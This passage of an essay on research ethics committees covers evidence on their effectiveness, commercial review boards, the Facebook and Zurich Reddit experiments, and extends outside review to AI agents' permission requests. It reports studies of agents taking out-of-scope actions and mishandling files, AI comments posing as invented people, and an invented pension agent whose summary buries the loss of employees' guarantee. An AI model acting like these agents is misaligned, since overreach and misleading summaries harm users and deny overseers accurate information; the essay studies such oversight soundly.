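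The figures also can't show that committees made these trials safe. Every trial had a committee's approval, so there was no unreviewed group to compare, and the rate without committees might have been 0.31 per cent or ten times that. Pfizer also had its own reasons to avoid injuring volunteers, regulators had examined the animal tests, and clinics screen healthy volunteers and watch them closely.

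It is also hard to tell from comparisons over longer periods whether committees prevent harm. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* treats Gelsinger's death as one of a few exceptions in a relatively safe modern system. SACHRP accepts that abuses such as experimenting on people without their consent seem to have become less common, but it is unsure how much credit IRBs deserve. Researchers are also better trained than they were in the 1960s and medicine is less secretive, which may explain some of the change.

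### Following the rules

American regulators inspect IRBs mainly to check that they follow the regulations. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections had assessed how well boards protect people. It explains that the agencies had not determined how to do it, although official bodies had been urging them to since 1998.

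Inspections are also rare. The United States has about 2,300 IRBs, and the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, inspecting every IRB once would take about 17 years. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven inspections a year. More inspections might not show whether IRBs prevent harm, because the most common faults in the FDA's warning and restriction letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections acknowledges that FDA inspectors are unlikely to report that an IRB accepted an unreasonable balance of risk and benefit.

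A board can therefore comply with the rules without protecting anyone. A consent form may contain every required item and still be unreadable. The board's minutes may record a discussion of risks in which every member misunderstood the drug. Coleman and Bouësseau write that an audit can show that a committee considered a study's risks and benefits, but not that it weighed them well. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a July 2026 brief from the American philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures, likewise says that a board could pass an inspection while approving research that puts patients at unreasonable risk.

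A board can also break rules, for example by keeping poor minutes, and still make the right decisions. GAO found that 52 per cent of routine inspections by the Office for Human Research Protections between 2010 and 2021 identified some breach by the board, but this doesn't mean that half of boards endanger people. Approving a study without enough information about its risks, as happened with the study Roche joined, is a much more serious breach than keeping poor minutes.

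Compliance offers some protection. A board that never meets cannot spot a dangerous dose, and a board may not learn of injuries if no rule requires reporting them. But rewarding boards for what inspectors can easily check may distract them from harder questions. Coleman and Bouësseau cite a study of federal enforcement letters that criticized "a culture of red tape rather than a culture of ethics". SACHRP compares the problem to schools teaching to the test.

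### Attempts to measure protection

GAO recommended that HHS bring together people involved in research to find ways to measure boards' effectiveness, and HHS agreed. GAO's suggestions included having boards audit each other's meetings, testing them with mock protocols, and surveying research participants. In 2009, GAO had tested three boards with a mock protocol for a device that didn't exist, and one approved it. When HHS revised the Common Rule, it had discussed a central database of adverse events, but it dropped the idea after many people doubted that figures from such different studies would be a valid measure.

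In its October 2023 response, SACHRP mostly recommended more of the existing measures, such as inspections, accreditation and training, along with research grants to find better methods. It admitted that the existing measures are only "proxies". It also considered judging whether a board's decisions are reasonable, meaning that a critic could see the board's point of view even while disagreeing. Boards could then differ over the value of a liver biopsy, but SACHRP accepted that reasonableness would be very difficult to measure consistently.

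OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) summarises a webinar the two regulators held on four approaches. One was to check on studies after approval. Pennsylvania State University audits the review process and visits research teams before they enrol anyone, to help them prepare for problems such as unexpected events. Such a visit could reveal that a clinic has no plan for a volunteer who falls ill. But even if an audit finds that researchers are following the protocol, the protocol itself may be unsafe.

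The second approach was accreditation and peer review, in which outsiders examine a board's procedures, interview staff and sometimes watch meetings. A speaker from the main American accrediting body reported that about 73 per cent of survey respondents thought accreditation had strengthened protection for participants. The respondents were 103 of the 253 administrators the body had approached, all from organisations that had chosen to seek accreditation. Their opinions have some value, but nobody compared injuries at accredited and unaccredited institutions.

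Luke Gelinas, who chairs a commercial IRB, warned against the third approach, judging boards by participants' experience. Participants may be hurt by bad luck after an excellent review, or come through a dangerous study unharmed after a careless one. They also can't easily tell whether the board or the researcher was responsible for a confusing consent conversation. He would instead ask whether the board had good reason for its decision given what it knew at the time. This seems the right way to judge the four disasters. By that standard, Roche's board was at fault for accepting thin evidence, but the London committee was not at fault for not knowing something about monkeys that scientists discovered later.

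The fourth approach was to study how boards deliberate. Laura Stark suggested looking at whose expertise members take seriously and which earlier decisions they follow. This could reveal why a board ignored a pharmacist's warning, but good discussions don't always lead to safe studies. The panel didn't agree on what effectiveness means, and the moderator, Holly Taylor, said nobody yet knew how to measure any of its components well.

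Taylor also helps to lead the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), a group formed in 2018 to study these questions. On a University of Pennsylvania web page, the group says that researchers have studied the burdens of review thoroughly but not its benefits, partly because it is harder to show that a board prevented harm than to record harm that occurred. This weakens both the critics' case and the defenders', because neither side can show whether the benefits outweigh the burdens if nobody has measured the benefits.

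Penn LDI's *Evaluating Quality Research Ethics Review and Oversight* reports that the ten existing measures of IRB quality concentrate on how boards are organised and how they work, and generally include little about what happens to participants. In July 2026, Arnold Ventures was still asking HHS to create performance standards and the FDA to develop ways of assessing boards, which suggests that the webinar had not produced an agreed measure.

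### A trial of ethics review

Resnik (2015), in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*, proposes testing ethics review the way medicine usually tests whether something works, by comparing people who get it with people who don't. This could be done through randomised trials or prospective cohort studies, which follow groups over time without assigning people to them. He argues that more research on boards' staffing, speed and consistency won't show whether they work unless it also collects data on participants' welfare and rights.

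The simplest trial of whether committees prevent harm would randomly assign some studies to review and let others start without it. For risky research, this would usually be illegal, and it would be hard to defend. People who think review prevents deaths could not agree to withhold it, and volunteers would need to know if their study had not been reviewed. An ethics committee would also have to decide whether the trial could let studies skip review.

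It would also need a very large number of people. Suppose 0.31 per cent of participants normally suffer a serious adverse event, and better review would cut this by a quarter, to about 0.23 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

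With p₁ = 0.0031 and p₂ = 0.002325, each group would need about 70,000 people. The actual requirement would be higher because people in the same study share the same drug and doctors.

A more practical trial would give every study its normal review and randomly assign half to receive extra safeguards. For early drug trials, these could be a librarian's search for old reports of harm, a pharmacologist's check of the doses, and a requirement to report any hospital admission to the board before the next dose is given. These safeguards address the specific failures in the four disasters. The trial would measure the value of better review rather than of review itself, but most countries are only deciding whether to improve review.

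Independent experts who didn't know which studies had received the extra review could compare each submitted protocol with the version the board approved. They would record which avoidable dangers the board had removed and which it had missed or added. This approach would need far fewer studies than counting deaths would. The researchers should still record injuries, and could test participants' understanding. Coleman and Bouësseau suggest having actors pose as volunteers to check whether staff explain a study as they promised the committee.

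The experts would sometimes notice a serious danger in a study that had received only the normal review. They would have to record that the board had missed it, then warn the board at once. The warning would make the two groups' injury rates more alike, so the trial would underestimate how many injuries the extra review prevents. It would still show how many dangers each kind of review had caught.

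The comparison would also miss faults that researchers correct before submitting a protocol because they expect a board to object. If London is right about incentives, these corrections could be a large part of what committees achieve. Researchers could look for this effect with a cohort study of minimal-risk research, where some American universities already allow lighter review of studies without federal funding. They could compare complaints, privacy breaches and participants' understanding at these universities with the same measures elsewhere, before and after the rules changed. Universities that choose lighter review may differ in other ways, so the result would be less certain than a randomised trial's. But the study would not remove anyone's protections, and HHS's planned exemptions could provide many more studies to compare if somebody starts collecting data before the exemptions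 take effect.

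## Whether committees are independent and cover the people at risk

Suppose a pharmacologist tells the liver board that the new drug's dose is too high. The warning protects nobody if the other members won't delay a trial that their hospital wants. Whether they will delay it may depend on who appoints them, who pays for their work and who can overrule them. The board must also receive the study, and some research on people never goes to a committee with the power to stop it.

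### Three ways to organise a committee

| | Board inside the institution | Commercial IRB | Public service, as in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The hospital or university | The company that runs the board | The public body that runs the service |
| Who pays? | The institution, sometimes with fees from companies | Usually the trial's sponsor | The government |
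| Who can overrule a refusal? | Nobody, but a company can take its trial to another hospital | Nobody, but the sponsor can try another board | A second committee, if the researcher appeals |
| Who else can block an approved study? | The institution and regulators | The institution and regulators | The hospital and regulators |

A hospital's own board knows the doctors who will do the biopsies and can easily check on them. But its members work for an employer that gains money and prestige from research, and they may be reviewing the work of a colleague who will review theirs next year. Some also have personal ties to drug companies. GAO cites a survey of board members at academic institutions by Eric Campbell and colleagues, published in 2015. Among members with a conflict of interest, 20 per cent did not always disclose it and 25 per cent had voted on a study in which they had one. Ten years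 earlier, 45 per cent of those with conflicts had not always disclosed them.

The members of a commercial IRB may have no connection with the researchers, but the company that runs it needs repeat business from sponsors. Federal rules keep a member with a conflict of interest out of a review, but they don't require a board to manage the conflicts of the organisation that runs it. In GAO's sample of 11 boards, five of the six independent ones had their own rules barring business staff from serving as members, and four of the five attached to institutions barred people who raise research money. These rules make it harder for a sales manager to pressure a member, but the company still has an interest in appointing members whom sponsors find agreeable.

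In England, the Health Research Authority runs the ethics committees that review health research, and their members are unpaid volunteers. A committee loses no income if a drug company dislikes its decision. Committees are less clearly independent of the government, which was paying for the coronavirus challenge trial that a specially convened committee approved in 2021. The Tuskegee study shows that a public body can itself do the harm. British researchers have a right of appeal, which helps when a committee is overcautious, but participants have no matching right to appeal against an approval.

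### The growth of commercial review

Commercial boards used to play a small part in the American system. GAO found from FDA records that the share of investigational drug research reviewed by independent IRBs rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, while the share reviewed by university boards fell from 56 to 42 per cent. GAO calls a board independent if it has no tie to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, so the category can include non-profit boards. FDA officials warned that the pandemic's disruption of research at universities and hospitals may have exaggerated the change in the last two years of that period.

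Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 per cent of the research reviewed by independent boards in 2021. Independent boards reviewed 48 per cent of all the research in the FDA's records, so these two companies handled about 44 per cent of the total. Both have backing from private equity firms, which buy companies, often merge them, and aim to sell them at a profit. Together, WCG and Advarra have absorbed at least 17 formerly separate boards.

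GAO traces the growth of independent boards partly to a 1981 FDA rule that extended review to trials run by doctors in private offices, who had no hospital board. Later, drug companies paid for more trials and wanted quicker answers. In GAO's sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two institutional boards took about 18. Four boards are too few to give a reliable average, and faster review isn't necessarily less careful. Paid members who meet several times a week can finish sooner than professors who fit reviews around their other work. University boards may also spend time trying to improve a study's design.

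Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed were concerned that an emphasis on profit or speed had made boards with private equity investors less attentive to harm. Another view in the interviews was that these boards have well-trained staff and deserve a high level of trust. Both opinions are hard to test because, GAO found, nobody has a good measure of how well any board protects people.

Federal inspections don't settle the matter either. The Office for Human Research Protections made no routine inspections of independent boards before 2022, because its authority over them was unclear until the Common Rule changed. Its first routine inspection found breaches. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards between 2010 and 2021, compared with 4 per cent for boards of all kinds. The difference is small, and many of the faults concerned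 paperwork.

Almost half of the FDA's inspections were at hospitals and other health care organisations, although their share of the drug research fell from 15 to 7 per cent over roughly the same period. Both agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how many protocols each board reports reviewing, and some of these numbers are wrong. One organisation with eight boards reported the total for all eight as the figure for each, so it appeared to review eight times as much research as it did.

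### The fictitious device

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how his GAO investigators had tested independent boards undercover. They invented a company, with a mailbox for an address, and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators wrote a vague protocol from information on the internet, made up a career for the lead researcher and forged a medical licence. They then approached three boards, which they had picked because these boards required less demanding initial paperwork than others.

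Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, approved the study. The investigators told it, falsely, that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Coast didn't check this in the FDA's online database, and it treated the claim as a reason not to assess the device's risks further. It asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, but not for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. Once it had the form, all seven board members voted to approve the study, and their minutes described the device as "probably very safe".

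The second board asked to see the animal results. Its manager later told the investigators that the device might cause a dangerous infection, and an employee called the protocol "junk". The third board wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions, and one member said the study was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators didn't know enough medicine to answer either board's questions, so they withdrew.

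Koustas (2009) reports in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* that the FDA found several violations in how Coast had approved the study, and that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. Within weeks, Coast decided to close. It had about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

The best defence of Coast is that ethics committees are not set up to detect fraud. Review relies on applicants to tell the truth, as the Gelsinger case showed, and none of the three boards questioned the forged licence. HHS did no better, since it registered a fake ethics board that the investigators had set up and then accepted the fake company's formal promise to follow the research rules. That promise named the fake board as the company's reviewer. Three employees were handling about 600 such registrations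 and applications a month. In Relias Media's *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation*, the head of the Office for Human Research Protections replied that a fictitious company would find it very hard to win competitive federal funding.

This defence excuses Coast for believing in the company but not for approving the device. The other two boards also received forged papers, but they still saw that the protocol lacked evidence of safety. The best defence of commercial review in general is that two of the three boards did their job. With only three boards tested, the true share that would have approved the study could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. GAO also didn't test any university boards, so its results can't show that commercial boards are worse than university boards.

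Even a few careless boards weaken the safeguard if a sponsor can look for one. If a quarter of boards would approve a dangerous protocol, a company that tried three at random would have about a 58 per cent chance (1 − 0.75³) of getting it past at least one. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each board about earlier reviews by other boards, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

### Whether a single-IRB rule would concentrate review

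The FDA's proposed single-IRB rule would probably send more work to the largest companies because, as some of GAO's experts pointed out, independent boards have more experience handling many sites at once. Sponsors who want the faster trial starts promised under Operation TrialBlazer would have another reason to choose these companies.

If the rule moved a quarter of the remaining drug research to independent boards, they would review 61 per cent of drug research (48 + 13). If WCG and Advarra also kept their 92 per cent of the independent share, the two companies would together review about 56 per cent. This isn't inevitable, because a university board can also serve as the single IRB. Four of the five institutional boards in GAO's sample already reviewed studies for other organisations.

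Those four boards routinely visited studies at their own institutions, but not the studies they reviewed elsewhere, where they relied on the other institution to report problems. If the liver trial had 30 sites and one board, that board might never see how doctors at most of the hospitals explained the biopsy.

Concentration would also make it harder to close a bad board. Other boards could take over Coast's 300 trials. But if two companies review 44 per cent of drug research, the larger reviews at least 22 per cent, and a regulator might hesitate to shut it down even for serious failures. A public body could keep the convenience of a single IRB by assigning each trial to a qualified board and setting the fee. The board would still be a business, but it could not attract customers by being lenient.

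### Research outside the rules

The investigators advertised the fake board that HHS had registered with the words "Fast Approval!", and a medical research company asked it to approve a new clinic for trials involving invasive surgery. Because the company was paying for the research itself and was not testing a product that the FDA regulates, a board of investigators with no medical training could have approved the clinic without even registering with a federal agency. The investigators turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

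The American rules depend on who funds a study and what product it tests, rather than on how dangerous it is, so a harmless interview study may need a board's attention while a privately funded trial of a new operation may not.

The same gap exists for experiments by technology companies. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* describes how Facebook altered some users' news feeds for one week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer positive posts from friends and others saw fewer negative ones, and the researchers counted the emotional words in what the users then wrote. The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) gives the number of users as 689,003. Those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

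The results caused an outcry when they appeared in a leading scientific journal in June 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main complaints were that users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no outside body had properly reviewed the study's ethics. Facebook argued that anyone who accepted the terms had agreed to its experiments. This is much weaker than informed consent, because the terms didn't tell users about the study or give them a way to decline it.

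Cornell University's ethics board did not review the Facebook experiment, although a Cornell professor, Jeffrey Hancock, was an author of the paper. According to the university's statement, which appears in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the board concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" because Facebook had carried out the experiment independently and he had seen only the results, not the users' data. But Hancock had taken part in the initial discussions. On the board's reasoning, academics can help plan an experiment and write it up without any review, provided that a company does the part that affects people.

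Critics wrote to the journal, the Office for Human Research Protections and the Federal Trade Commission to ask for better rules. One letter relied on an old version of Cornell's agreement with the government. An update to The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) corrected this and reported that Cornell now promised to apply the Common Rule only to federally funded research.

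A board might not have stopped the experiment. The members might have decided that a slightly gloomier news feed was a minimal risk and that asking for consent would have spoiled the result, two of the main conditions for waiving consent. They could still have told Facebook to leave out teenagers and to inform the users afterwards. With so many participants, even a rare harm would have been worth discussing. If the change had seriously upset one user in 10,000, that would have been about 69 people.

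### Advice that did not bind

A committee saw the plan for the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit beforehand but could only give advice. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The researchers used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, to find out whether the comments could change people's minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that there were more than a thousand comments, some written as invented people, such as a survivor of sexual assault or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

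The people who replied didn't know they were in a study or arguing with a machine. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a message in which the researchers admitted to the forum's moderators that they had broken its rule against AI-generated comments. They said that telling people would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

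The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that their study would be "exceptionally challenging", a spokesperson told 404 Media for its article *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee recommended that they justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its opinion was "not legally binding", and the researchers ran the study in secret and broke the rules. Swiss law gives some committees binding powers over health research, but this was a study of persuasion.

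After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but would not try to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks, including trauma, minimal. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers later decided not to publish, and the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

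The university's view of the risk is plausible for each reader separately, since people who argue with strangers online often meet liars. But the experiment may also have harmed the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. London's comparison with a common pasture fits this case well, because the researchers stood to gain a publication, while everyone who uses the forum would share the loss if its members stopped believing each other.

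The moderators had worked with other researchers and said they were happy to help people who asked first. They might well have refused this request, but that is a poor reason not to ask. The researchers could also have tested their comments on volunteers who knew that a machine had written some of them, although this would have shown less about how people respond when they suspect nothing.

If the committee had had the power to make binding decisions, it might still have approved the study, since the university thought the risks were small. But it could have made its recommendations conditions of approval. The researchers would then have had to find a design that followed the forum's rules or drop the study.

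### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Some people at risk are not in the study, such as those a government might later watch with a new surveillance program. The Common Rule's instruction on long-range effects normally keeps American boards from considering them. Much AI research has no human participants, so it may not go to a board at all.

In 2020, Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to deal with such harm. It has no legal power over researchers. Instead, they cannot receive a grant from a participating programme, such as that of Stanford's institute for AI research, until they have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

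1. Applicants add a statement to their proposal, usually a page or so long. It describes the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and what the researchers will do in their own project to reduce them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on their scientific merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
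4. The panel either clears the proposal or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It then makes a recommendation to the institute, which has the final say.

The panel asked for plans to reduce the risks because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. One group of researchers proposed building AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with different groups of students.

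The outcome was less reassuring for a workplace stress detector, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After some discussion, the researchers promised to explain the device's privacy protections in all their papers. These explanations might influence other scientists, but they would not restrain an employer who bought a version without the protections.

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals. The researchers may have dealt with its concerns, or academics may be reluctant to deny colleagues a grant. Bernstein and colleagues were aware of the second possibility, and kept the first comments anonymous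 to protect working relationships.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37 per cent of those whose projects had passed at once would do so only if they had to. About 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, but with so few answers, the true figure could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change, though one of the four was considering making privacy the main subject of the research.

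The researchers' main complaint was too little guidance. One medical researcher said the hard part was deciding how much an ethical concern mattered, and that the ESR hadn't helped to judge whether a project's benefits outweighed its dangers. Ordinary ethics boards also struggle to decide what is "reasonable", and the ESR has to decide this for effects that may be years away.

These results show that researchers tolerated the review and that some found it useful, but not that it prevented any harm. Bernstein and colleagues note that they had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied for the grants because they liked the idea of the review. The panel also had no members from the communities that the research might affect.

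The ESR has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute, reported in November 2024 that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. Bias was a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, and worsening existing inequalities in 60 per cent. One team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the ESR for more help, which led it to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

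Stanford HAI wants the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American research, to ask its own applicants about possible harm to society. This would extend the idea to many more universities. A company that pays for its own experiments, as Facebook did, could still avoid the requirement because it wouldn't need a grant.

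## Outside review as a second safeguard when people approve AI actions

Stanford's panel reviews AI projects before researchers carry them out. A different problem arises once people use AI agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Before doing something risky, many agents ask permission from their principal, the person or organisation they act for. That request can fail for the same reasons as a consent form.

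Suppose an AI agent that runs a small firm's payroll proposes restructuring the firm's pension plan. It gives the owner a 30-page proposal and a one-page summary, and asks her to approve. She can authorise the change without being able to assess it, since she may understand pension law no better than a heart patient understands a trial protocol. The summary she reads was also written by the agent that proposed the change, much as patients usually hear about a trial from the people running it.

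Unlike a patient, who accepts a risk to their own body, the owner would mostly be risking her employees' retirement money. This makes outside review easier to justify, because under Mill's principle society may protect people who haven't agreed to a risk. But a researcher partly uses the patient to gain knowledge for others, while the agent is supposed to serve the owner. An outsider who blocks the agent is interfering in the owner's business, and needs a better reason than the possibility that the owner will choose badly. Her employees' interests are one such reason, and London's argument about shared trust may be another, since a few disasters could put people off reliable agents too. The owner may also face dozens of requests a day, while a patient normally signs one consent form.

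### How people respond to approval requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To see how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

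The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Anthropic was also comparing them with an automated check that it was about to make the default. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits evidence from real projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. They also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review in the last tenth than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. However, the AI-written code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

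In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that went too far.

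A second group had help from an AI model, which let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The model referred all seven out-of-scope actions, but users still approved them 46.1 per cent of the time. The requests described each action neutrally, so a reviewer who gave reasons for concern might have had more effect. Still, this is some evidence that a second safeguard needs the power to stop an action as well as the ability to notice it.

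The remaining participants wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8 per cent of the out-of-scope actions the agent asked about. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control. Out-of-scope actions aren't always harmful, and almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 15 of the 23 rule-writers who were asked to let the agent read their bank transactions agreed, which is more worrying.

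The wording of requests is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that technical users can judge raw commands but other people typically can't. A programmer would have the same difficulty with a request about a pension plan.

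*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents' only alternative to constant requests was an AI check, which users can't always control. Another possibility, modeled on research ethics committees, is an independent reviewer who can refuse approval.

### What "Dial E" borrows from ethics committees

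Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (March 2026), propose letting institutions veto the transfer and military use of AI research. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments achieve little because the people who write them can't stop anything. Their models include IRBs, nuclear inspections and export controls, and they list six mechanisms worth copying. Their veto doesn't cover an AI agent's everyday actions, so the last column of the table extends their list to the pension case.

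| What an IRB has | Counterpart in "Dial E" | Possible counterpart for an agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a study starts | Review before anyone publishes or licenses the research | Review before the agent acts |
| Review as a condition of funding | Funding only for institutions with a veto system | Pension providers that act only on reviewed plans |
| Protection for people who refuse | Safeguards against retaliation | Reviewers whom the agent's developer can't dismiss |
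| Oversight during the study | Monitoring of systems in use | Checks while the agent carries out the plan |
| Documented procedures | Grounds for a veto, set in advance | A published list of actions that need review |
| Members with varied backgrounds | Veto bodies with varied expertise | Specialists and someone who speaks for the employees |

Sahoo and colleagues concede four limits of IRBs. The boards consider only risks to people in the study, and they have no authority over how others later use the findings. Their quality varies, and an institution's culture can undermine their authority. The first limit would be the most damaging for a panel on AI actions to copy, because the panel would protect the owner who approved the action and ignore the employees, who had no say. Sahoo and colleagues' own proposal avoids this by giving affected communities binding votes.

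They are less cautious about whether IRBs work, and hold that the boards have "demonstrably constrained research harms" because studies as bad as Tuskegee are now rare. SACHRP was less sure how much credit IRBs deserve for this change. Their mathematical model doesn't settle the matter either. It represents how enforceable a restriction is when *n* people or organisations share responsibility for it, each with a probability α of cooperating:

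enforceability without a veto = αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

With their default values of six parties and α = 0.95, this comes to about 0.13. With a veto, they set enforceability at 1, so they assume that a veto works perfectly, which a critic of IRBs would dispute.

### Reviewing a system, a class of actions or one action

Most proposals modelled on ethics committees concern whole AI systems or research projects. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) considers review boards for research that might lead to AI far more capable than people. It warns that such boards would have to judge the risks correctly, could overlook secret projects, and might have no power over research in other countries. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) covers boards set up by AI companies and reports that Google DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold,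 its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) describes boards inside organisations that examine both the technical and the social effects of algorithms.

A board of this kind could tell the firm's owner that an agent is generally competent with pensions, but not whether this plan suits her firm. Similarly, a regulator's approval of a drug doesn't show that a particular patient should take it.

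Ethics review of AI research has another problem that would also affect the review of agents' actions. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) found that ethical concerns about a paper submitted to an AI conference often come from only one reviewer. If the conference rejects the paper and the researchers submit it elsewhere, the new reviewers may never hear of the concern. The paper proposes requiring researchers to disclose earlier concerns in confidence, and adding a first ethics review while they can still change their experiments. A similar disclosure rule for AI agents would make it harder for an agent's owner to try one panel after another until one approved her plan.

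*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) suggests IRBs as a partial model for a different purpose, which is to protect AI systems whose own welfare might matter. The AI system would then take the place of the research participant.

Reviewing a class of actions means deciding in advance how to treat every action of that type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk actions, such as web searches, and keeps a record. It notifies the user of medium-risk ones and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. It waits for the user's approval before doing anything costly or irreversible, although the user may be the person least able to assess such an action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would cause. The framework blocks dangerous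 actions, allows low-risk ones and leaves the rest to the user.

The sorting can go wrong. Yan used an AI model to classify the tools that agents use, such as programs that send email or make payments, and simulated a ban on each type of action. Bans based on its classifications missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4 per cent of those they should have allowed.

Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, reviews individual actions and can block them, but it belongs to the company that makes the agent. None of these proposals would send an ordinary user's individual decision to an outside panel.

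An ethics committee reviews one protocol at a time, and a protocol may cover thousands of blood tests. This is broader than reviewing one action but narrower than reviewing a class of actions. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a plan, and people seem to review plans more critically than single steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission. Some users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different program, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

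### An invented pension plan

In layered review, an action needs both the principal's approval and clearance from an independent reviewer, either under the reviewer's rules or by its decision. The following invented case shows how this might work.

The firm has 40 employees and $3 million in its pension fund. The agent has found a provider that would save $20,000 a year in fees. But the current contract guarantees a minimum income to the nine employees closest to retirement, and moving the money would permanently end that guarantee. In its summary, the agent puts the saving on the first line and lists the guarantee near the bottom as "legacy terms".

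The reviewer's rules sort the agent's actions by how unusual, serious and reversible they are:

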